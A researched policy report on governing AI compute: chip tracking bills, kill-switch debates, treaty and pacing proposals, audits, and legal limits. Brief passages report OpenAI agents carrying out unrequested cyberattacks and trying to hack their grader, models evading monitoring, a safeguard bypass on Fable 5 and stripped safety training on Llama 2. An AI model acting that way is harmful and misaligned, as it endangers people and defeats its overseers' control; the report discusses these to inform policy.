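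In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location verification. That month, a U.S. House of Representatives redraft of the bill extended the 180 days to one year and named the methods that would count:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site
- periodic certification by an American company, or its subsidiary, that it still controls all the chips
- ping-based verification through a trusted landmark server
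- any other method that the Commerce Secretary finds can establish location with significant confidence

The list made the bill easier for companies to accept, since an American cloud company with data centres abroad could certify that its chips were all present without modifying them. It also made the standard less strict than CSET's, because a company's own certification is weaker evidence than an inspector's visit or a signed reply.

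The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, said he wanted confidence that exported chips would not reach the Chinese military. Members can support that aim whether they want to sell more chips abroad or fewer.

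Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the committee version's deadlines are too long. Exported chips would need a basic mechanism within one year. Commerce would have two years to study stronger mechanisms, up from one in the original, and could take another two to require them, so they might arrive four years after enactment. The committee's version also changes "shall" to "may", so the Secretary would no longer have to require the stronger mechanisms found appropriate. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be random, because a company that knows when inspectors are coming can borrow or move chips beforehand.

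In June 2026 Huizenga offered the bill as an amendment to the 2027 defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) added intermediate deadlines. Commerce would have 210 days to report to Congress on the mechanisms it planned to propose, and 270 days to publish draft regulations. If a bill with these deadlines became law in December 2026, the report would be due in July 2027, the draft regulations in September and the final rule in December.

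| Version | Permitted methods | Basic mechanism required | Stronger mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Not listed | Within 180 days | Study within one year; mandatory within two more if found appropriate |
| July 2025 redraft | Audits, company certification, pings, other reliable methods | Within one year | Mandatory within two years of a study if found appropriate |
| March 2026, committee | Several options, including audits and pings | Within one year | Study within two years; optional within two more |
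| June 2026 amendment | Audits, company attestation, pings and others | Within one year | Study within two years; optional within two more |

The June text contains other concessions to industry. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could also waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and Commerce's other powers couldn't deal with the competition from foreign chips. Before granting a waiver, it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. The rules would cover only chips for AI data centres, and would not apply to chips inside the United States. Commerce would be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of where every exported chip is and who uses it, whereas Rehman would make this record compulsory.

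The original bill would also have had Commerce study ways to verify a chip's workload and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could include slowing them down or switching them off. The June 2026 text omits both studies. The July 2025 redraft, which came before the committee vote, and the June 2026 amendment, which came after it, both state that nothing in them directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.) The June text adds that it doesn't direct the Secretary to require location checks that involve physical changes to the hardware.

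Under these clauses, the act doesn't direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, but it doesn't ban one either. The June text preserves the Commerce Department's other enforcement powers over exports. An administration that wanted kill switches couldn't claim that Congress had ordered them, but it might still try to make them a condition of an export licence. Someone who supports the act as a way to rule out remote disabling is therefore relying partly on the restraint of future officials.

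The version that congressional leaders have agreed to put in the defence bill would, according to Faisal, require location tracking or inventory monitoring. Elizabeth Warren, who supports it, told the Senate hearing on 3 December that any chip leaving the United States "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

### Whether tracking is feasible

The chip industry has opposed the act largely on technical grounds. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, joined other trade groups in a letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The groups wanted a full review of feasibility and standards before Congress passed anything, and warned that the requirements could cost too much without achieving their aims. In March 2026 the SIA called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

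But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the act, says Nvidia told him privately that chip tracking is feasible. Foster is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises his interview with *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Nvidia's representatives reacted to his technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. A sponsor's recollection of private talks is weak evidence by itself, but other sources support it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns for the act, quotes Nvidia as having already called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Reuters' *US lawmaker targets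 Nvidia chip smuggling* (2025) also reports that independent experts said the technology was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips.

Nvidia has since started to use something similar. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the tool to help combat smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The tool uses server data and signal delays to check whether chips are where they should be, and already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia did not say when the requirement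 would begin, according to Voltgrid News.

This announcement makes it hard to maintain that location checks are infeasible in general. The SIA's narrower complaint, that nobody has tested them at the scale the law would require, still has some force. One hundred thousand GPUs are a small part of the world stock, which Epoch AI put at about 20 million H100 equivalents in May 2026. Nvidia's tool also runs at companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia, and it has not been shown to withstand a smuggler trying to break it. The trade groups want validation "at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect. The Center for AI Safety replies that nobody can validate a system at that scale without first deploying it.

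Feasibility also depends on the deadline. Transformer reports objections that major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years, which would make the original 180-day deadline impossible to meet. IAPS thought that a software rollout could take as little as six months. The current one-year deadline fits the software approach, and Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* sets out a range of methods that policymakers could introduce in about that time. The deadline would be unrealistic for a guarantee processor, but the June text doesn't direct anyone to build one.

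### Nvidia's case against kill switches

In August 2025, after Chinese authorities had questioned the security of its chips, Nvidia said publicly that its products contained no kill switches or backdoors and shouldn't have any. It argued that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", only vulnerabilities that engineers must remove (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). Anyone who discovered a secret way to disable chips, or stole the keys to it, could use it too. The more chips had the feature, the more damage one theft could do, and the owners of those chips include hospitals and banks as well as AI developers.

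This is a strong argument against remote disabling, and it applies to renewable licences too, since an attacker who blocked renewals could also shut down an entire data centre. It is much weaker against location checks. A ping-based scheme needs no backdoor, keeps the owner's data private and can't stop the chip. Like any software, the code that answers pings could contain bugs. The June 2026 text would have Commerce examine whether stronger mechanisms create new vulnerabilities.

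Nvidia's commercial worry applies to all four functions. Foreign customers may not distinguish between a chip that reports its location to an American server and one that the US government can switch off. If they trust neither, some will buy from Huawei or another Chinese supplier, and the United States will lose both the sale and the means of tracking. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether the world would still trust American technology under such rules, and whether controls in the chip can replace enforcement by institutions. As with the H200, China's limited capacity to make good chips limits the threat of lost sales for now.

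Some critics also expect location checks to lead to more intrusive controls, and Foster's plans give them a reason. In 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips and to stop them from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls. The Chip Security Act covers only tracking. Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before each chip could connect.

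## Limiting training worldwide

Foster's licences would control who may operate advanced American chips. Other supporters of compute governance want to limit what anyone may train on such chips, including companies in their own country. The most complete plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for two decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban large training runs everywhere, possibly for decades.

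By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think nobody knows how to give such a system goals that people would want, and that a system built with today's methods could kill everyone, whichever country built it. If so, keeping ahead of China offers no protection. They defend the claim about goals only briefly, because they think a much weaker claim is enough. Many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and governments take strict precautions against far smaller risks, such as those from nuclear power.

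Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pact between only those two countries might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. They therefore want the United States and China to lead a coalition that eventually covers every country. The two would be the first members of an executive council governing the agreement, and each could use its own intelligence services to verify the other's compliance.

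### The caps on training

The draft bans new training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, but smaller runs need neither. The ban starts at a hundredth of the usual American reporting threshold. At the 40% utilisation and $1.80 per chip-hour assumed earlier, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 29,000 H100-days and costs about $1.3 million. A run of 10^22 operations costs about $13,000, so many university projects would need approval.

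The ban would also have stopped models that were close to the frontier in 2025 but only slightly above the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train R1, and that OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, a model anyone can download. People could keep using existing models but not train new ones at that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they would let the coalition change it later.

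A second rule would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% utilisation they could complete a run of 10^22 operations in 18 days, so a small group could still evade the approval rule. A run of 10^24 operations would take the group five years. The limit is very strict compared with existing law. A laboratory with three ordinary eight-chip servers would exceed it, whereas Biden's executive order required reports only on clusters of about 101,000 H100s or more.

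### Finding and watching the chips

The coalition would have to find existing chips, track every new one from the factory, and check what they are all used for. Tracking new chips is the easiest part because so few companies make them. To find existing chips, governments would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, whistleblower tips, intelligence work and short-notice inspections. They would then gather the chips in monitored facilities.

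Scher and colleagues argue against registering only new chips and waiting for the old ones to become obsolete, because the danger depends on how many chips remain hidden, however small a share of the total they are. If 1% of the world's roughly 20 million H100 equivalents went uncounted and someone assembled them in one place, they could perform 10^24 operations in about three and a half hours. Voluntary registration would not reassure anyone either, since China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

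Inspectors at each site would first have to determine whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at the start. Controls inside the chips could later reduce the number of inspections and allow more kinds of work. Other treaty proposals rely on such controls from the start. Ansari describes a "Global Compute Pause Button", proposed by Ramiah and colleagues, in which tamper-proof chips stop when they reach a set number of operations. Since such chips may take until the 2030s to become widespread, a treaty signed soon would have to depend on inspectors, as the MIRI draft does.

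### Limits on research, and countries that stay out

A fixed cap becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and a developer could train it without asking for permission. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

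The draft therefore also bans research that advances general AI or would make cheating harder to detect. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, which Scher and colleagues consider feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Developers doing medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research. Work on specific applications such as self-driving cars could continue. This part of the agreement governs people and ideas. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

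Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. Members would offer them security and the use of AI infrastructure for permitted purposes if they joined, and might impose sanctions if they did not. If a country or group still pursued superintelligence, members could escalate to other ways of disrupting the work, which Scher and colleagues compare to past interventions against breaches of arms control agreements. A government that signed would have to consider which of these measures it was willing to take.

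Critics worry that monitoring computers and researchers on this scale would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger but think the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. That reply works only for readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon, since anyone who thinks it is a century away would see little benefit in the surveillance.

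The draft also assumes that the halt comes before models can do much of the work of AI research. It controls training and mostly leaves the use of finished models alone. Scher and colleagues say that once a model can do that work, governments will have to control its use as well, which would require more invasive measures. According to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. If he is right, the 2025 draft may already be too permissive to achieve its purpose.

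### ControlAI and the earlier compute-cap treaty

Two years before MIRI's draft, Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, and Akash Wasil proposed a worldwide cap in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Their treaty would ban the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. They wanted to stop companies racing to build what they called "godlike AI". They based the proposal partly on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

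The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons while the other members promise not to acquire any, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons for every member. A compute cap that binds everyone resembles the chemical convention. American export controls are closer to the nuclear treaty, since they leave the United States free to continue training.

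### Pacing instead of stopping

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, proposed "pacing" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Pacing means improving AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training. He cites AI's recent acceleration and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

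Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023 made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He thinks researchers can learn enough from current models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. MIRI's researchers, by contrast, want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. They also doubt that a year or two would be enough.

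Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its training methods and safety promises as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
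3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

None of these steps requires a limit on compute. The first two govern what companies do and how quickly they do it. According to *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), Amodei had come closer to compute governance in June, when he proposed third-party tests for models above a compute threshold and a government power to block their release. But the threshold would only determine which models to test.

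In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in December he said he would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. That narrows his disagreement with MIRI, whose proposed agreement also depends on verification and China's participation. MIRI's researchers are much more optimistic, however, that governments could achieve both.

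Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's own company is winning the race and asks whether the industry should police itself. Outside evaluators would partly address this objection, since they could expose a company that broke its promises. But the companies will still decide how fast is too fast until legislation does.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

Any agreed pace of AI development needs a way to measure progress. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also called for an industry slowdown in September. In November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training.

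For each token in a test text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which here is 2, meaning the model is as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

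Pachocki expects models to gain further transformative abilities as they reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which abilities. He proposes "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone for crossing a limit is finding a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning to see what it intends.

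A loss limit would govern the result of training, however much compute went into it. A company that found a better algorithm could train a stronger model under MIRI's compute cap, but it would reach a loss limit sooner. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentator from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, thinks for that reason that loss is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone. Loss limits would therefore need fewer restrictions on research than a compute cap, at least for the first stage of training.

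Comparing companies by loss per token is awkward, however. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose that two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 910. If one company divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,820, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50. Regulators could avoid this problem by testing every model on the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

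Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised more serious objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first objection is that a limit on loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. According to Kaplan's figures, reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored only 137 on a scale of overall ability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. GPT-4o had about the same loss as o3 but scored 127, as Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) also notes.

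OpenAI's history supports Kaplan here. Mowshowitz observes that the loss of its models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so most of the company's progress came from later training. But loss has fallen quickly since GPT-5.3, and a limit would restrain more now than it would have then.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how fast models would keep improving under a limit on loss. Among models that anyone can download, ability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as that of the best ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, so gains that now take a year would take about 23 months. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers directly, partly because companies under a limit would put more effort into the methods still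 allowed.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat and give up almost nothing, by training a model in a way that worsens its loss without making it less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has an infinite loss on any text containing one, yet could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but they would need access to the company's training methods and data to catch subtler ones.

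Third, a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measurements reflect the dangers more directly than loss does, but a company can take them only after training the model, whereas a regulator can know the compute beforehand.

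Larsen and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still favour a loss limit as a first standard. They worry most about an "overhang", in which companies keep discovering better algorithms while the limit applies and can use them all at once when it ends. A thief or a company that broke the agreement could use them even earlier. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research on pretraining algorithms, which brings back one of the most controversial parts of MIRI's draft.

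### Dean and Larsen's plan to reallocate compute

Another way to slow progress is to limit how much of its compute a company spends on making models more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how a company could prove that it had done this:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, measured in chip-hours. Each entry records who ran the job, on what type of chip and when. Depending on the job, it also records the model, the code and data, and whether the output feeds into training. Entries for research jobs link to any further jobs or AI agents that they start.
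2. The company converts all chip-hours into a common unit such as H100 equivalents. AI classifiers and human reviewers then decide which jobs count as capabilities work. Anything that makes models more capable counts, even if it also improves safety. The company also estimates how much of its hardware stood idle.
3. The company publishes the share of compute that went to each purpose, perhaps every two weeks. It explains its methods, estimates its error rate and describes some 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities work.
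4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In their example, a company without pacing uses 66% of its compute for capabilities work and 19% to serve customers. (The 66% appears to include 2% that serves customers but also provides data for training.) With pacing, it uses 20% for capabilities work and 51% to serve customers. The company could therefore earn more from its chips while it slowed down, which makes this plan easier to accept than one that leaves the chips idle.

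The cut is about 70% if the company's total compute stays the same. But if total compute grew 3.3 times, 20% of it would be as much compute as the original 66%, so a lasting slowdown would require the permitted share to keep falling. The plan also creates its own overhang, because the company could quickly move its chips back to research.

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic audit would be reliable during a real slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could keep the error at about 6% even then. If this means 6% of a company's total compute, one that reported using 20% for capabilities work might really be using 26%. That would still be far below 66%, but the error would matter more if rivals had agreed to stay within a few percentage points of each other.

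Two of the loopholes that most worry Dean and Larsen are research on computers outside the company's log and capabilities work labeled as something else. Neither requires an outright lie, since staff with a target to meet may classify borderline projects in whatever way helps them meet it. Some customers also forbid the company to keep transcripts, which leaves an auditor less to check. Dean and Larsen would put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial reports or under a regulation with real penalties, to give executives more reason to make sure the disclosures are true.

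### Which instruments each plan needs

Dean and Larsen's plan governs compute directly, though it limits the use of chips rather than their number. MIRI's agreement governs compute and research. Amodei's plan governs companies' conduct, while Pachocki and Kaplan would judge models by their measured performance.

| Plan | Needs | Could do without | Would work against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement | Approval and reporting of training runs; export controls on countries that stay out | KYC checks and on-chip controls, while inspectors are at every large site | Export controls aimed at a member |
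| ControlAI founder's 2023 treaty | Reporting of large training runs, with independent checks | On-chip licences, if inspectors can do the work | Export controls aimed at a member |
| Amodei's pacing plan | Reports to evaluators; export controls on China, in his view | KYC checks and on-chip controls, for the first two steps | None directly in the first two steps |
| Pachocki's common limits | Reporting of loss and other measurements | Export controls, KYC checks and on-chip controls, among willing companies | None directly |
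| Kaplan's broader measures | Reporting of test results | Export controls, KYC checks and on-chip controls, among willing companies | None directly |
| Dean and Larsen's reallocation | Detailed reporting of compute use; KYC records to find rented chips | Export controls and location checks | Licences that ration total operations |

All these plans need some reporting, but existing reporting laws would supply little of it. A 10^26 threshold would reveal the runs that MIRI wants to monitor or ban only if they used at least a hundred times the compute of MIRI's limit. It also would not reveal a model's loss or the share of compute used for research.

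Export controls divide the plans more sharply. Amodei wants to keep them on China while the two governments negotiate. MIRI would apply them to countries outside the coalition. If the agreement works, China should be one of the coalition's two leading members, and American controls on China would then restrict a member. People disagree about whether keeping those controls in the meantime makes China more or less willing to join.

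KYC checks matter most to Dean and Larsen's plan, because a company could appear to cut its research while continuing it on chips a partner rented elsewhere. A cloud company's records of its customers and their owners could reveal this. On-chip licences would be much less useful to the plan, since a simple count of operations doesn't show whether a chip is being used for research or to serve customers.

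## The case for governing compute sparingly or not at all

A worldwide limit on training would give some authority the right to inspect computers in every country and shut down those used to break the rules. Milder policies also give officials new power over a resource that more and more people rely on. Critics of compute governance ask who will hold that power, what they will learn about other people's work, and which laws allow it.

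### Power over everyone who needs chips

Anyone who needs AI chips depends on whoever can ration them or switch them off. A government could use that dependence to reward loyal companies or punish critics, and large developers could lobby for requirements that smaller rivals can't meet. Ball also expects pressure from schools, hospitals, banks, lawyers and media companies. All of them have something to lose from AI, and a central regulator would give them one place to lobby for slower or less useful products.

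People who favour open models, whose weights anyone can download, also worry about concentrated power. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued in the 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing and surveillance would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to build strong models. Everyone else would get only the access those organisations chose to sell, and fewer people could study the models or build defences with them. AI dangerous enough to justify such control may also make the people in control very hard to challenge.

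Sastry and colleagues cite Howard and accept much of this. They write that governments could use compute governance to "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". One reply is that a few private companies already hold this power because they own most of the world's AI compute, and that a public authority answerable to courts could restrain them. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues saw no sign that compute providers were using their position for political ends, but thought this could change.

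Another reply is to divide control of compute. Sastry and colleagues describe a speculative scheme in which chips would start a very large training run only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic signatures, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. No single party could then start a dangerous run, but each would gain the power to block a harmless one.

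### The safeguards that Sastry and colleagues propose

Sastry and colleagues recommend five limits on compute governance:

1. Leave out consumer hardware, chips not designed for AI, and small-scale use.
2. Collect as little private information as possible and keep it secure.
3. Control compute in advance only where the possible harm is too large for anyone to compensate afterwards.
4. Review the thresholds and the list of controlled chips at least once a year.
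5. Limit by statute what regulators can control and ask for, and provide for public consultation, judicial review, whistleblower protection and public reports.

The first limit helps hobbyists and small developers the most. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. A rule that covered only those chips would not affect someone who adapts an open model on a gaming computer, even for harmful ends. Researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta, with a single GPU and $200. Sastry and colleagues accept this gap and suggest using the compute that governments can oversee to develop defences against misuse of the rest.

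Consumer and industrial computing may also become harder to tell apart. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues considered it technically infeasible to train a model across a very large number of scattered machines. A year later Ball noted that developers could already train modestly sophisticated models on distributed networks. If the method improves, regulators will have to cover more ordinary hardware or let some large runs go unregulated.

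The safeguards address the worry about power only if governments adopt them, and several measures already go beyond these limits. Commerce's proposed identity rule covered even the smallest foreign cloud customers, MIRI's draft treaty would reach many university projects, and BIS's remote-access rule took effect before the public could comment.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Events in June 2026 bear on these worries. On 2 June the Trump administration issued an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation with AI companies on the release of frontier models. Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it gave access to its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that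 the company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help make a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. A senior official said much the same in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too. It also complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

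An earlier dispute made the government's motives harder to judge. According to the R Street Institute, President Trump had ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities. This doesn't prove that officials wanted to punish Anthropic, but the government could have answered that suspicion by publishing its evidence and the standard it applied, and at the time it published neither.

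On 26 June, Commerce exempted selected partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Public access to Fable 5 returned after 18 days, according to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. DW, citing a letter Reuters had seen, reports that Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government. Officials reportedly completed a general framework for frontier models in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. In October, outsiders still didn't know which models it covered, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*.

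This case is only indirect evidence about compute governance because Commerce did not restrict anyone's chips, but the method came from chip policy. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has fairly regularly sent private "is-informed" letters telling exporters they need a licence for particular sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to China. In June, Commerce used such a letter to shut down an American company's main products at home and abroad. If Anthropic's chips had needed renewable licences from the government, officials could have stopped the models without the company's cooperation.

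The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that any regulatory choke point will become a tool of political power, however good its original intentions. Others think the case shows the need for a proper law. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* (2026) calls the order the worst kind of licensing because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. Rasser argues that the government resorts to blunt tools because it has no standard process for judging models. Anthropic itself wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair statutory process.

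The June order weakens the argument for having no law, because officials who lacked a suitable power improvised one. But a new statute would protect companies only if it constrained the officials applying it, and an administration willing to impose a licence ten days after promising a voluntary approach might stretch a new law too.

### What monitoring can reveal

Most compute governance involves collecting information long before anyone's computing is shut off, and that information can be sensitive. A hospital may process patients' records on rented chips, and a company's pattern of use may reveal an unannounced product. Frontier developers often keep even the amount of compute behind a model secret, because a rival could use it to estimate the cost of copying the model. If a government collected such details from every leading developer, foreign spies could target them all in one place,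 and a leak could help the countries that export controls are meant to hold back.

Monitoring inside the chip raises harder questions. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) asks who would verify the data and how they would keep it secure. It cites the FBI's 2016 demand that Apple provide access to a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple fought the demand, and the FBI hired someone else to break into the phone before the court heard the dispute. The case therefore left open whether the government can compel a company to provide such access.

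Bernabei and colleagues would limit chips to reporting a few facts, such as whether a training run had passed a compute threshold. Their other example, snapshots of the model's weights, would disclose far more. A thief who obtained the complete weights could run the model, so the regulator would have to guard the snapshots as carefully as the developer guards the original.

Heim and colleagues reply that cloud companies can base useful checks on records they already hold. Governments already require these companies to report some illegal material, such as images of child sexual abuse. Sastry and colleagues hope that cryptography will eventually let a regulator learn only whether a computation complied with the rules. Arms-control experts have developed similar "information barriers" for checking nuclear warheads without exposing their secrets.

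These replies work best for rules that count operations. A rule that depends on how the customer uses the compute, such as BIS's exemption for recommender systems, needs more intrusive checks and may require access to the customer's code and data. A crude limit on operations protects those secrets, but it also catches harmless work that closer checks could exempt.

Large AI companies have objected to monitoring less than concerns about secrecy might suggest. Bernabei and colleagues point out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for American leadership in creating an international agency to verify compute use. His testimony is some evidence that developers would tolerate monitoring, but little evidence about their customers, who also have secrets and did not testify.

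### What the law allows

US agencies have firm authority over chip exports and much weaker authority over most other uses of compute. In 2024, federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The Supreme Court also expects agencies to show clear permission from Congress before deciding questions of vast economic or political importance. A national licence for large training runs would probably need such permission, which Congress has not given to any agency.

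| Measure | Existing federal authority | Likely challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of training runs | The Defense Production Act, which Biden's revoked order used | The act concerns defence supply, and compulsory disclosure may raise free-speech claims |
| Export controls on chips | The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Limited, because the act restricts judicial review |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Emergency powers against foreign cyberattacks | No clear authority over American customers |
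| Limits on remote access | Conditions on exported chips | BIS's earlier opinions that remote access is not an export |
| Location checks and on-chip licences | Conditions on export licences | No clear authority over chips sold at home |
| Licences for training runs | None | Congress would have to create the power |

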